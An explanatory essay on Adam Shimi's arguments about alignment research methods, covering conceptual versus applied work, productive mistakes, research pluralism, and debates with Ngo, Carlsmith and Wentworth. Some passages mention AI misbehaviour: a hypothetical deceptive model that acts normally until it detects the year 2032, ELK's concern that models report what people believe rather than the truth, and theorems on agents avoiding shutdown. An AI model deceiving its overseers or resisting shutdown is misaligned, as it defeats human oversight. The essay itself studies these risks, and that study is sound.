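# Adam Shimi's case for research pluralism and productive mistakes in AI alignment

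## Shimi's essays and the division into conceptual and applied research

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. The systems that most worried alignment researchers in the early 2020s did not exist yet, so much of the field's work was arguing about what they would be like and how they might go wrong. Between August 2021 and November 2022, the researcher Adam Shimi wrote a series of essays about how to do research in such a field. He thought researchers should pursue many lines of research in parallel and expect most proposals to fail, because they can still learn something from a failed proposal.

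Shimi came to alignment from theoretical computer science. At the Université de Toulouse he worked on distributed computing, in which separate machines cooperate by sending messages that may arrive late or never. *Derivation of Heard-Of Predicates From Elementary Behavioral Patterns* (Shimi, Hurault and Queinnec, 2020) showed how to build complex models of such systems out of simple ones. Shimi then became an independent alignment researcher and began studying the history and philosophy of science, partly through two months of self-training that he described in *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*.

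By April 2022 Shimi was working at Conjecture, a new for-profit company in London. *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Conjecture, 2022) named Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as founders and listed venture investors such as Nat Friedman and Sam Bankman-Fried. Most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained open language models. Shimi led the company's epistemology team, which studied how research produces knowledge, and was to manage a structure for independent researchers.

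The essay on conceptual and applied research came first, on 30 August 2021. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), on why flawed proposals can be worth making, followed on 9 April 2022, the day after Conjecture's announcement. That summer Shimi published *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (2022), about two forms research takes, and *Levels of Pluralism*, about where diversity in research matters. The epistemology team's agenda, *Methodological Therapy* (2022), appeared on 22 September. In November Shimi looked back on Refine, the incubator where he had tried to apply these ideas.

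### Two kinds of work

Shimi's short post *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) proposes that people stop talking about "alignment research" as if it were one thing.

Conceptual alignment research, as Shimi defines it, begins with deconfusion, which means taking a notion that people discuss vaguely and making it clear enough to reason with. His examples are work on deception, HCH, universality, abstraction and power-seeking. HCH is a thought experiment in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. An overseer has universality, roughly, if it knows everything that the system it supervises knows. Conceptual research also includes searching for solutions to the problems that deconfusion reveals.

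Applied alignment research tests these ideas by experiment. It also adapts existing fields to alignment, such as deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Shimi did not mean this description to make applied work subordinate to conceptual work. In an appendix, he criticises an older picture of the field for reducing applied research to implementing other people's theories.

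Shimi expected some work to fall between conceptual and applied research, and he did not mind, since he was not trying to separate good research from bad. He applied the labels to pieces of work rather than to people, so one researcher can write a conceptual post and then run an applied experiment on it.

Shimi argued that conceptual and applied research each fail without the other. If only conceptual research succeeded, people would understand in the abstract what to do but have no way to turn that into working systems in time. If only applied research succeeded, they would be very good at building and inspecting models that could in principle be aligned, but would not know what to watch out for or where to steer. He called alignment a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same payoff, so a gain for one camp cannot be a loss for the other. He was partly addressing himself,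 since in several conversations he had used "real alignment research" to mean the conceptual kind and had noticed only hours later that he did not believe it.

### Who gained from the field's growth

A dispute about publishing helps clarify the purpose of the distinction. Shimi had earlier proposed a journal or conference for alignment. David Manheim and Ryan Carey replied that ordinary machine learning and computer science venues could accept alignment papers, and that researchers should push to publish there. Shimi was unconvinced but could not work out why.

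Carey's comment, which the essay quotes at length, described real progress. NeurIPS and AAAI, two large AI conferences, had introduced keywords for safety, so safety papers were likely to get reviewers who were on average neutral or even mildly sympathetic. About ten safety papers had come out in the past year, and their authors would review the next year's submissions. But Carey said it was "very hard to publish" work like "Logical Inductors" (on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them) or "AI safety via debate" (on training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge). He thought this was an acceptable tradeoff for belonging to a prestigious field.

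Shimi answered that both exceptions are conceptual research. Machine learning conferences were opening up to applied papers, while conceptual papers appeared at best in workshops, which carry much less weight for peer review, jobs and tenure. So almost all the recent gains in building the field had gone to applied research, and the drawback Carey considered acceptable fell almost entirely on conceptual research. Shimi kept his proposal for a new journal but limited it to conceptual research, which he now realised he had meant. His evidence was thin, consisting of two titles from someone else's comment and his own impression that the main venues almost never took such work.

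Shimi gave a historical explanation for why he kept having to defend conceptual research. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that did conceptual work, was "pretty much the whole field of alignment". Anyone who wanted to do something else had to push back against the most influential people in the field, and Shimi suspected that many applied researchers had defined themselves as the alternative to MIRI. The habit of pushing back remained in 2021, although applied work had by then far outgrown conceptual work in people, publications and prestige. Applied work was part of machine learning, produced experiments, and used skills that universities teach and students want. Conceptual research depended on the few newcomers who had struggled with posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion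 site, for long enough to know what was going on.

Shimi gave no counts for any of this, and incentives may be only part of the explanation. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A note about differential technological development* that many people can observe the behaviour of present-day systems at the same time, while work that needs a good theoretical framework is more serial. In the worst case, such work has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the framework. If Soares is right, applied research would have absorbed newcomers faster even if conferences had been fair. His point also matters for Shimi's larger programme, because adding people in parallel helps less where each step has to wait for the one before.

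### The objections

The longest exchange under the essay was with Rob Bensinger of MIRI and started from the appendix, where Shimi contrasted his division with a MIRI blog post by Luke Muehlhauser on going from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Shimi wrote that most of the field had given up hope of "formalizing all of philosophy" and then implementing the result. He added that clear thinking matters more than formal notation, and that informal work often does more to produce it.

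Bensinger did not recognise the view. He took Muehlhauser's post to mean only that researchers start with fuzzy questions and try to move in more formal directions. Its main example, Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, was itself a case of deconfusion. Shimi admitted to hyperbole but said that he and people he mentored had come away from MIRI's work thinking they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute anything. Bensinger conceded that MIRI had explained itself badly. He said its researchers had tried to sketch how one might align a general AI, immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, and wanted to resolve those so they could return to the sketch.

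Bensinger also raised a harder case, asking whether MIRI's work since 2017 running software experiments on foundations for AI outside the current machine learning paradigm was conceptual or applied. Shimi replied that the experiments were applied and the rest was conceptual. He added that this applied research lacked the usual benefits, since it was not publishable at the big conferences and did not belong to an accepted paradigm.

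That remark weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. If applied work outside mainstream machine learning is just as hard to publish, then his argument about conferences was partly about distance from mainstream machine learning, not just about conceptual versus applied research. Bensinger went on to propose a grid that separates these two factors. One axis runs from "prosaic AI" (systems built with roughly today's methods) to "novel AI" (systems built on new principles), and the other runs from "whiteboards" to "code". Shimi found the grid useful but said it recorded which route to aligned AI people believed in, whereas his own distinction separated types of research with different methods, standards and needs in field-building. He has a point about methods and standards, but the grid seems more useful for field-building because it places MIRI's experiments far from mainstream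 machine learning, which fits the difficulty of publishing them.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, suggested that "conceptual" might just mean "explicitly and unabashedly talking about AGI & superintelligence" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and "applied" might mean talking about existing algorithms in the hope that the results would scale. Shimi agreed that the clusters look like that from outside, but thought the difference in methods mattered too. To illustrate this, he classed Byrnes's post "Value loading in the human brain: a worked example" as applied because it adapts an existing field, neuroscience. He classed another of Byrnes's posts, "Thoughts on safety in predictive learning", as conceptual, even though much of it is about existing algorithms.

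Paul Christiano is a larger-scale example of the same point. Shimi cited him in 2022 when a reader asked how someone could be a conceptual researcher and also work on present-day methods. Christiano coined the term "prosaic alignment" for the problem of aligning systems that people build with roughly current machine learning, but most of his contribution has been ideas. In iterated amplification, for instance, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, the model learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* credits Christiano with "useful conceptual contributions" but doubts that his later, more mathematical research will help, arguing that progress in deep learning has come from experiments and hacks. Conjecture likewise planned both conceptual and applied research on the same prosaic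 problem.

### "Conceptual" as hard to check

Four years after Shimi's essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term "conceptual research" more narrowly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, asked whether AI systems could take over alignment research, and in particular whether anyone could tell if they were doing it well. He sorted research by how people evaluate it. Some work improves a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Some resembles normal science, where experiments and formal proof let experts eventually settle most disputes. People can evaluate the rest only by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result shows who was right. He called this last kind conceptual research and gave philosophy and futurism as paradigm cases.

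Carey's two hard-to-publish papers show how Carlsmith's account differs from Shimi's. Shimi counts both as conceptual without qualification. Carlsmith also lists the 2018 debate proposal as conceptual, but adds that it would have counted as empirical if it had been possible to test it straight away. His account would split "Logical Inductors" in two. Its theorems are not conceptual in his sense, because a reader can check them formally, but whether its formal definitions capture good reasoning is a conceptual question that no proof can settle. Shimi's label describes what researchers do, while Carlsmith's also depends on when they do it and what tools they have.

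Carlsmith drew the line there because people have a poor record of judging such work, so they would find AI-produced conceptual research the hardest to trust. He hoped to automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. He was also "cautiously optimistic" that building an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts would not require major conceptual advances that are uncheckable. This weakens Shimi's claim that conceptual and applied research need each other, but only up to that point, because Carlsmith still assumed that the full path to safe superintelligence requires conceptual work. He also observed that some people think conceptual research is nearly all that matters and others think it irrelevant, which is the dispute Shimi had tried to end in 2021.

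Readers disputed the definition in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. One reported finding two figures for how long neurons take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. The commenter believed the lower figure came from measuring how fast the chemical leaves the gap between neurons and assuming that reabsorption removes it, when it mostly drifts away. Repeating the experiment would reproduce the wrong number. Somebody has to suspect that the experiment isn't measuring what the experimenters think it is, which is conceptual work even in ordinary biology.

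Carlsmith answered that he was classifying research by the tools used to evaluate it, not by the thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside his category of conceptual research because others could test it. The commenter objected that a human can usually check an AI's report that a paper is missing a key idea, but has nothing to check if the AI reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that this difficulty affects AI research in every science, so it gives no special reason for pessimism about alignment. That seems right as a comparison between fields, but an overlooked assumption in alignment could do much more harm than one in neurotransmitter studies. Another reader wanted to drop the categories and speak only of progress that is easier or harder to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this was what ultimately mattered, but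 he wanted to keep track of what makes the difference, and he considered experiments and formal methods among the most important factors.

The contrast also appears in arguments over whether alignment is an unusual science. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research is not so drastically different from other fields, though it takes seriously the worry that alignment depends more on conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research does, and that such breakthroughs are harder to get from an AI than "normal science". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that alignment research involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and that AIs doing this research with no intention of sabotage could still produce a compelling but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, which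 might lead people to deploy a misaligned system.

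## Why flawed proposals can still move research forward

Shimi began *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* by saying that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal. He also thought the field was making progress, and the essay explains how he could believe both. He did not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. No existing proposal is good enough to solve alignment.
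2. People rarely solve a big scientific problem with one clearly adequate idea. They usually build the solution out of many ideas that were each partly right.
3. A wrong idea can reveal bits of evidence, Shimi's term for pieces of information about a problem, which often lie hidden in what people already know. Later work can keep those and drop the rest.
4. Any single angle on a problem yields less and less new evidence as people work on it, and nobody is good at every angle.
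5. So a field should support varied researchers who make mistakes and learn from them fast, and should not wait for an obviously convincing answer.

Alignment researchers liked to ask each other which colleague they would want ten copies of. If Shimi is right, this is the wrong question, because ten copies of the best researcher would all be good at finding the same evidence.

The phrase in the title goes back to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who with his friend Yutaka Taniyama formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimura wrote in 1989 that Taniyama had "the special capability of making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction", and that he had tried in vain to imitate him. Shimura also wrote that Taniyama was "by no means a sloppy type", although a popular retelling by Simon Singh, quoted in Math for Love's *Good Mistakes, Constant Mistakes*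 (2009), calls him "sloppy to the point of laziness". Shimura's account suggests that Taniyama had an unusual gift that others are unlikely to acquire by trying.

Shimi drew on history, including two cases from chemistry, to support his claim that big problems are rarely solved in one step. Copernicus's model, with the sun at the centre, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, has advanced more by asking why some problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Shimi pointed out that even Einstein, an apparent counterexample, had a lot to build on, including the hypothesis that moving bodies drag the ether along and many failed attempts to unify mechanics with electromagnetism. Henri Poincaré, who had worked on the same problem, was the better mathematician. In Shimi's telling, Einstein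 succeeded because he had a knack for seeing what known physics already implied, and stronger mathematicians then developed his theory.

The Einstein case distinguishes mathematical talent from the ability to find evidence, but it is weaker support for variety, since someone could equally conclude that a field should look for its own Einstein. The essay also gives no real evidence for diminishing returns. If Soares is right that deep theoretical work has to be done in sequence, some lines of research may yield little for years and produce results only for those who stay with them.

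### Seven agendas, each with a doubt and a benefit

Shimi took his way of reading proposals from Paul Graham, an investor in startups. Graham noticed that nearly all very successful companies had looked lame at first. When he hears a lame-sounding idea he therefore asks what Microsoft it might be the Altair Basic of. (Altair Basic, a programming language for a hobbyist computer, was Microsoft's first product.) Shimi treated seven alignment agendas in this spirit, giving for each a reason to doubt it and something he thought it had contributed. Four of them were:

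| Agenda | Shimi's doubt | The benefit he saw |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth's natural abstractions: very different minds may arrive at the same high-level concepts | The hypothesis may be false, or may give no practical way to extract the concepts a system uses | It reframes the worry that a slightly wrong account of human values could be disastrous |
| Evan Hubinger's training stories: explicit accounts of how training will produce the intended model | It may be the wrong frame for arguing that a system is safe | It clears up misunderstandings about whether models learn the goals their training rewards |
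| Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism: a theory of learning for agents that cannot fully describe their world | It may miss the problem of inferring human values, and its generality makes it hard to share | Its mathematics is powerful and suits problems of self-reference |
| Andrew Critch's RAAPs: harmful social processes that persist whichever agents take part | Competitive pressure may be too weak to cause the harm | It brings in structural thinking, which the field had neglected |

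The benefits are modest and hard to check. Several consist of an idea clarifying something or getting people talking, which almost any proposal that attracts attention will do. A stricter test is whether later researchers could use part of the work, and the other three agendas are old enough to be tested this way.

In 2021, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. If they reward answers that look right, the model may learn to predict what people would believe instead of telling the truth. Shimi disagreed with ARC's constraints, its statement of the problem and every proposed solution, but he liked how ELK pushed people either to solve it or to explain why they couldn't. ARC's prize contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000,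 according to Longterm Wiki. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents the problem as a core difficulty in alignment.

ARC itself turned to "heuristic arguments", which are explanations of a model's behaviour that fall short of proof but give good grounds for belief. A model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because somebody will be smiling, or because somebody will have tampered with the camera. In its paper on the idea, quoted in the forecasting question *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*, ARC hoped that such arguments could tell cases like these apart.

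In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described one offshoot, ARC's work on estimating the chance of a catastrophic output too rare to turn up in random samples. A deceptive model might, for example, behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary sampling before then would not reveal the problem, so Hilton argued for examining the model's internals. His team tested methods on language models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. ARC has since reported fairly general methods that rival sampling on certain mathematical estimation problems, and one of its researchers wrote that 2025 had brought the fastest conceptual progress since 2022.

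So ELK was productive in Shimi's sense because it led to a research programme with its own theory and experiments, but it has not led to a solution. In a discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of the approach argued that a good way of scoring explanations should exist, by analogy with how ordinary training finds good models. That is a reason to keep looking, but ARC has not yet found the scoring rule.

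Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems show that, in many environments and for most goals, an optimal agent keeps its options open, which often means gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Shimi wondered whether the theorems left out how agents spend power, and whether the set of goals Turner averaged over reflected how real systems get their goals. Still, he thought formalizing the informal argument had made its subtleties easier to see.

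Both doubts concern how well the theorems fit real systems, not whether the proofs are right. Because Turner stated his assumptions exactly, a critic could point to the one that might fail in practice, which a vague argument would not have allowed. Making that criticism possible is a smaller achievement than predicting how real systems will behave.

Steven Byrnes's agenda is based on the assumption that people may one day build AGI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does. He studies what kind of built-in rewards would give such a system good motives, and looks for clues in how the brain produces human social instincts. Shimi was not convinced that brain-like AGI would come before AGI based on ordinary machine learning, but he thought Byrnes had found a robust way to apply results from neuroscience to alignment. Shimi's doubt looks stronger now than in 2022, since the leading systems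 descend from that period's language models. Whether the agenda was a mistake, and if so a productive one, depends on what kinds of systems follow the current ones.

### Telling good mistakes from bad ones

One commenter on the essay agreed that a successful field will probably contain a variety of approaches, but doubted that pushing for variety brings success. In the commenter's view, variety should ideally result from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way. Researchers who aim directly at variety may give up on rigour too early and produce "wacky approaches", as the commenter admitted to having done. This concern mattered in practice because Shimi announced Refine six days after the essay.

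The same commenter accepted that many great ideas had first looked like garbage, but suspected that a lot of garbage had looked like garbage too. Graham's exercise can't show whether the good ideas shared features that people could have recognised at the time, because it starts from companies that succeeded. Another reader guessed that Shimi would set a minimum standard, and pointed to his remark that all the researchers he reviewed understood the basic arguments for why alignment is hard. The commenter thought this was a good start, but it only helps decide who should generate ideas, not which ideas they should work on. Aiming for a full solution seemed wrong to the commenter, and so did aiming for long shots.

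Shimi's later essay *Historiographical Compressions* (2025) partly explains why flawed proposals can help, though it is about Ada Palmer's book on how historians invented the Renaissance. Shimi argues that people simplify because they cannot hold very complex models in their heads. When an expert debunks a simple picture, readers tend to ignore the criticism, swing to the opposite view, distrust the whole field or become vaguely less sure of everything. Palmer avoids this by offering a new simple picture, in which each age found in the Renaissance whatever would make its own rulers or ideas look legitimate. Shimi wrote that even if Palmer is wrong, others can examine her model and turn a "likely productive mistake" into better history.

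This suggests that a useful mistake is definite and compact enough for other people to criticize in detail, as ELK and Turner's theorems are. But compact ideas also spread easily when they are wrong. A commenter on the 2025 essay complained that readers often pick up an interesting claim from a reviewer who knows little about the subject and then repeat it as settled.

Another objection from the 2022 discussion weakens the historical examples more. Alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, so it is not enough for a bad-looking idea to turn out useful for something. In Shimi's example of computer science, the people arguing over the foundations of mathematics wanted to make mathematics secure, but their work helped create a different field. Einstein is a better precedent because he solved a problem that his predecessors had been working on directly.

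### Ngo's demand for a compelling insight

Two weeks after Shimi's essay, Richard Ngo (2022), in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, proposed a test that seemed to conflict with Shimi's view. Someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight so that listeners can see it is the type of idea that would matter if true, even if they aren't persuaded that it works. "Time is relative" passes easily. Ngo admitted some exceptions, including Turing machines, which might have looked like a complicated mess before Turing did anything with them.

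Ngo considered eight candidate insights in alignment and judged none powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem. He thought clever people overrated them because alignment is adversarial, in that the same optimisation that pushes a system towards general intelligence also pushes it towards misalignment. Without a strong insight, researchers who keep patching a proposal are more likely to end up with a flaw they can no longer spot than with a proposal that works. If so, a mistake in alignment can be worse than unproductive, because it can leave people confident in something unsafe.

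Shimi replied that Ngo's test was too strict, and that applying it early would eliminate the mistakes that lead to breakthroughs. He predicted that the history of any great solution, traced back far enough, would include a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea. He accused Ngo of judging Darwin and Einstein by their finished theories but Turing by his unfinished one. He also cited Galileo, whose change to the meaning of rest and motion would have looked at the time like changing the rules of the game.

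Ngo said he was "a fan of productive mistakes" but denied the double standard, since Darwin's insight had needed decades of further work. His main concern was that outsiders could not tell whether a researcher was claiming a possible solution or just the best direction available. He had spent a long time working through Hubinger's posts on myopia (AI systems that care only about the short term) before finding the assumption he rejected. He would be happy if his essay did no more than lead people to say they had never claimed a solution. Shimi agreed with that, and said he was suspicious of people who claimed to have found a path to alignment.

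A commenter called carboniferous_umbraculum suggested applying Ngo's test to claimed breakthroughs but not to the choice of what to work on. This distinction settles most of the dispute, and Shimi accepted that productive mistakes and compelling explanations could go together. The worry about flaws that nobody can spot remains. Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced AI, raised a different objection, that alignment is engineering. He pointed out that spaceflight needed no special insight, only the work of improving and combining many components.

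Engineers can usually test those components, but Shimi doubted that alignment researchers could rely on such tests. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, which he wrote that June, lists six assumptions that make problems in other fields tractable but may fail in alignment. Two of them are that researchers can observe what they study and that they can safely try again after a failure. He asked alignment researchers to check such assumptions openly, a habit he called epistemological vigilance. Productive mistakes therefore have to happen mostly on paper or in small experiments, where finding the error depends on argument.

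### An unsolvable problem, or too little time

Another commenter objected that Shimi had assumed alignment was solvable. Mathematicians once looked for a general formula, using only arithmetic and roots, for solving equations of the fifth degree, before proving that none exists. The commenter wanted at least a few "oddballs" to try to prove alignment impossible, because failed alignment could kill everyone, unlike a failed startup, which hurts few people. Shimi replied privately that he was very open to impossibility arguments, and sent a classic paper on such proofs in distributed computing, his old field. In a footnote to the essay on vigilance, he added that if there were good reasons to think alignment impossible, researchers should check them and use them to persuade everyone to stop the race.

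Impossibility proofs fit Shimi's argument well, since they are an extreme case of learning from why a problem is hard. In a comment on Ngo's essay, iivonen wanted formal work showing that almost all AGIs are unsafe, in the way that almost all real numbers are irrational. But such a result would not show that people cannot build a safe AGI, just as the rarity of rational numbers does not stop anyone from naming one. In January 2025, *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* criticized researchers for still asserting solvability in a single sentence, sometimes supported only by a loose analogy.

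Even a solvable problem may take too long to solve. Shimi thought the field had 5 to 15 years and conceded that fundamental science had usually needed far more. He proposed speeding up science by studying what had held earlier researchers back and how they had uncovered hidden evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, the near end of Shimi's range, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lessons from the history of science also take time to find and apply, and ELK remains unsolved more than four years after his essay.

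## How research can be diverse, and the two shapes it takes

Researchers who expect most proposals to fail, as Shimi did, still have to decide what to vary. Ten people could try ten methods on one precisely stated problem, or they could each state the problem differently. In July 2022 Shimi published an essay that divides pluralism, the pursuit of several lines of research in parallel, into four levels. He ignored psychology, social structures and limited resources to ask what the ideal strategy would be, but admitted that these factors might matter too much to leave out.

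### Four levels and a map of evidence

Individual pluralism is variety in the methods, ideas and analogies of a single researcher or research tradition. Approach pluralism is variety in how people attack a problem that they all state in the same way. Operationalization pluralism is variety in the choices that turn a vague problem into a concrete one. For example, aligning systems built with today's machine learning and aligning brain-like AGI are two operationalizations of the alignment problem. Problem pluralism is variety in the problems people work on.

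Shimi pictured a problem as a space with many dimensions, in which bits of evidence lie about like objects. Some form dense clusters, which he called veins, and others are scattered. People are bad at thinking in many dimensions, so they look at the space through simplified views that bring out some of the evidence and hide the rest. Operationalizations are these views. The picture gives a condition for each level:

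| Level | When pluralism pays | Shimi's example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The evidence is scattered, with no rich vein to mine | Reconstructing a Maya sacrifice |
| Approach | There is evidence in more than one place | Electrolysis |
| Operationalization | Several views are reasonably productive, even if one is much better | Chemical formulas |
| Problem | Evidence about another problem bears on the original one | None found |

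The Maya example comes from the philosopher Adrian Currie, who calls historical scientists methodological "omnivores". Archaeologists at Tikal had found two partly cremated men in a fifth-century pit. To work out what had happened, they combined damage to the bones, isotopes that indicate where the men came from, missionaries' reports, oral traditions, architecture and imagery. They could not have learned much from any one source. Einstein and Boltzmann, by contrast, had strong principles that led them to productive lines of inquiry, so they could manage with few methods. Shimi added that their success doesn't show that more methods would have been useless.

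The model is hard to use in advance, because nobody knows where the evidence is before looking for it. Shimi knew this, and described the next step, making the criteria applicable to alignment, as "massive". His condition for operationalizations also holds only if we ignore limits on resources. If one view is far more productive than the others and there are only fifty researchers, it may be better to assign nearly all of them to that view. Still, the model separates claims that people easily confuse, since a field may need many approaches even if each researcher does best with a single method.

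Shimi drew on the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang for approach pluralism. When chemists began passing electric currents through water in 1800, hydrogen and oxygen appeared at electrodes that could be inches apart. This was puzzling if the current was splitting individual particles of water. Chang's chapter *Electrolysis* covers nearly a century of rival explanations, including Johann Ritter's theory that water was an element and the two gases were compounds of water with electricity. Svante Arrhenius explained why the gases appeared apart by arguing that water already contains charged ions. Chang holds that Arrhenius could do this only because three competing systems had each survived long enough to contribute something.

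### Counting the atoms in water

Shimi's best example is about operationalization. Chemists in the early nineteenth century knew that hydrogen and oxygen always combine in a ratio of about 1:8 by weight. Suppose a hydrogen atom weighs 1. If water is HO, each oxygen atom goes with one hydrogen atom and must weigh 8. If water is H2O, the two hydrogen atoms weigh 2, so the oxygen atom must weigh 16. Chang (2012) explained in *Water* that chemists could work out the formula from the atomic weights or the atomic weights from the formula, but at first they knew neither.

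More careful weighing could not settle which system of atomic weights and formulas was right. A note in another of Chang's chapters, *HO or H2O?*, shows how to produce endless rival systems by halving the atomic weight of any element and doubling the number of its atoms in every formula. If oxygen weighs 8 instead of 16, water becomes H2O2 and carbon dioxide becomes CO4, and the new system is as consistent as the old one.

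John Dalton, who founded chemical atomic theory, broke the circle by assuming that water had the simplest formula, HO. Amedeo Avogadro used gas volumes instead. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, so if equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, water should be H2O. But this reasoning predicted one volume of water vapour, and experiments produced two. Avogadro proposed that the particles of both gases are pairs of atoms, which separate when they react. Most chemists thought this arbitrary. Many believed that opposite electrical charges held atoms together, so two atoms of the same element should repel each other.

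Chemists spent decades with incompatible tables of atomic weights. Leopold Gmelin gave oxygen a weight of 8 and wrote water as HO. Jacob Berzelius and Charles Gerhardt both gave oxygen 16, but Berzelius wrote water as H2O and Gerhardt as H4O2. Chang distinguishes five systems of atomic chemistry, each with its own aims and laboratory work. One group weighed compounds, another passed currents through them, a third measured gas volumes, a fourth classified organic substances by their replaceable parts, and a fifth tried to work out the geometry of molecules.

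Chang gives most of the credit for the eventual agreement to the chemists who studied replacement. Alexander Williamson treated alcohol as water with one hydrogen atom replaced by a group called ethyl, and ether as water with both replaced. If water had only one hydrogen atom, the second replacement would be impossible. Chemists could thus count atoms without first assuming their weights, and with two hydrogen atoms to one oxygen, the 1:8 weight ratio gives oxygen an atomic weight of 16. The formulas from this work also matched those from gas volumes well enough, and by the 1860s most chemists accepted H2O.

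This is better evidence for pluralism than a story in which many people try and one succeeds, because replacement supplied something that weighing never could have. It is less forceful when applied to alignment, because the chemists took half a century and all five systems gave them something to do in a laboratory. Rival operationalizations of alignment often give researchers only more arguments to compare.

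In *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, Kusch (2015) challenged Chang's use of an earlier episode, the defeat of the phlogiston theory of combustion, as evidence for pluralism. Chang thinks chemists abandoned phlogiston too soon, and he wants scientists to maintain incompatible systems for what each can teach them, even without the prospect of a single true theory. Shimi's argument does not require this view, since he wanted several lines of research to solve one problem.

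Shimi also offered a case of success with only one operationalization. Comparative linguists have reconstructed much of the sound of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of languages from Hindi to English. They treat similarities between languages as inheritance from a common ancestor and explain most differences by changes in sound, and later evidence has confirmed some very specific predictions. Shimi, who was still reading about the subject, noted that the idea of common descent apparently began with a biblical account of how languages spread. His model can describe in hindsight that linguistics had one good operationalization and chemistry had several, but a linguist in 1800 could not have used it to tell which situation the field was in.

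### The pull of easier problems

Shimi was sceptical of problem pluralism and could not find a historical example of it working. If researchers have many problems to choose from, some will be easier, and those will get the attention. He called this "Avoiding The Hard Bit", a name he borrowed from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Favouring easier problems does little harm when the aim is general knowledge, but alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve.

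In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argued that most of the field had gone this way. He compared safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, a newcomer called Alice spends a few months on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Another newcomer, Bob, spends the same months on debate between AI systems and gets some small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth thought psychology also contributed, because people who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to solve it, flinch, and find a reason to work on something else.

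If he is right, Shimi's levels are less separate in practice than in theory. Alice and Bob both set out to work on alignment, and a funder who supported both would be practising pluralism in approaches or operationalizations. But if the funder then rewards visible results, only Bob's work continues, and the field ends up working on a different problem without anyone having decided to switch.

Wentworth took it as given that most alignment research is like Bob's and referred readers to earlier essays. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the researcher Leo Gao sympathised with the complaint about much current work but thought Wentworth was judging the whole field against an ideal. Gao recalled that older specialists in language and vision had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and so not progress towards real intelligence. That view became harder to defend as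 the networks improved.

Wentworth replied that people can often tell when work is not progress. His test was whether the work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can yet predict. Gao answered that the result of this test had been just as unclear for GPT-2, an early language model that many academics disliked, and that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, might now be in the same position. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability and thought it could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time.

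That is a significant concession, because interpretability produces plenty of tangible results and his story about Bob would seem to apply to it. Steady output therefore seems to be a poor sign of whether someone is avoiding the hard part. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* went further and defended something close to problem pluralism. The reviewer wrote that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the problem directly. Shimi's condition allows for this when evidence from one problem bears on the other, but people may not learn whether it does until much later.

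### Many new approaches or a few mature ones

Roman Leventov agreed with Shimi that alignment needs several theories at once, but thought the field already had enough. In 2023 he wrote *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to a training programme for alignment researchers. In the discussion below it, he objected to Shimi's statement that the field needed "far more" conceptual approaches. Leventov thought the best number was probably five to seven, or even fewer.

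Leventov argued in *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories* that people are too complex for any workable mathematical model to capture everything they value, so researchers should use several theories of human values at once and stop looking for a single one that will solve the problem. In his invented example, one theory might cover 90% of the complexity of human values, a second might bring the total to 95%, and a third to 97%. He would choose existing theories that are scientifically sound, that labs or influential researchers have already taken up, and that engineers can build into software.

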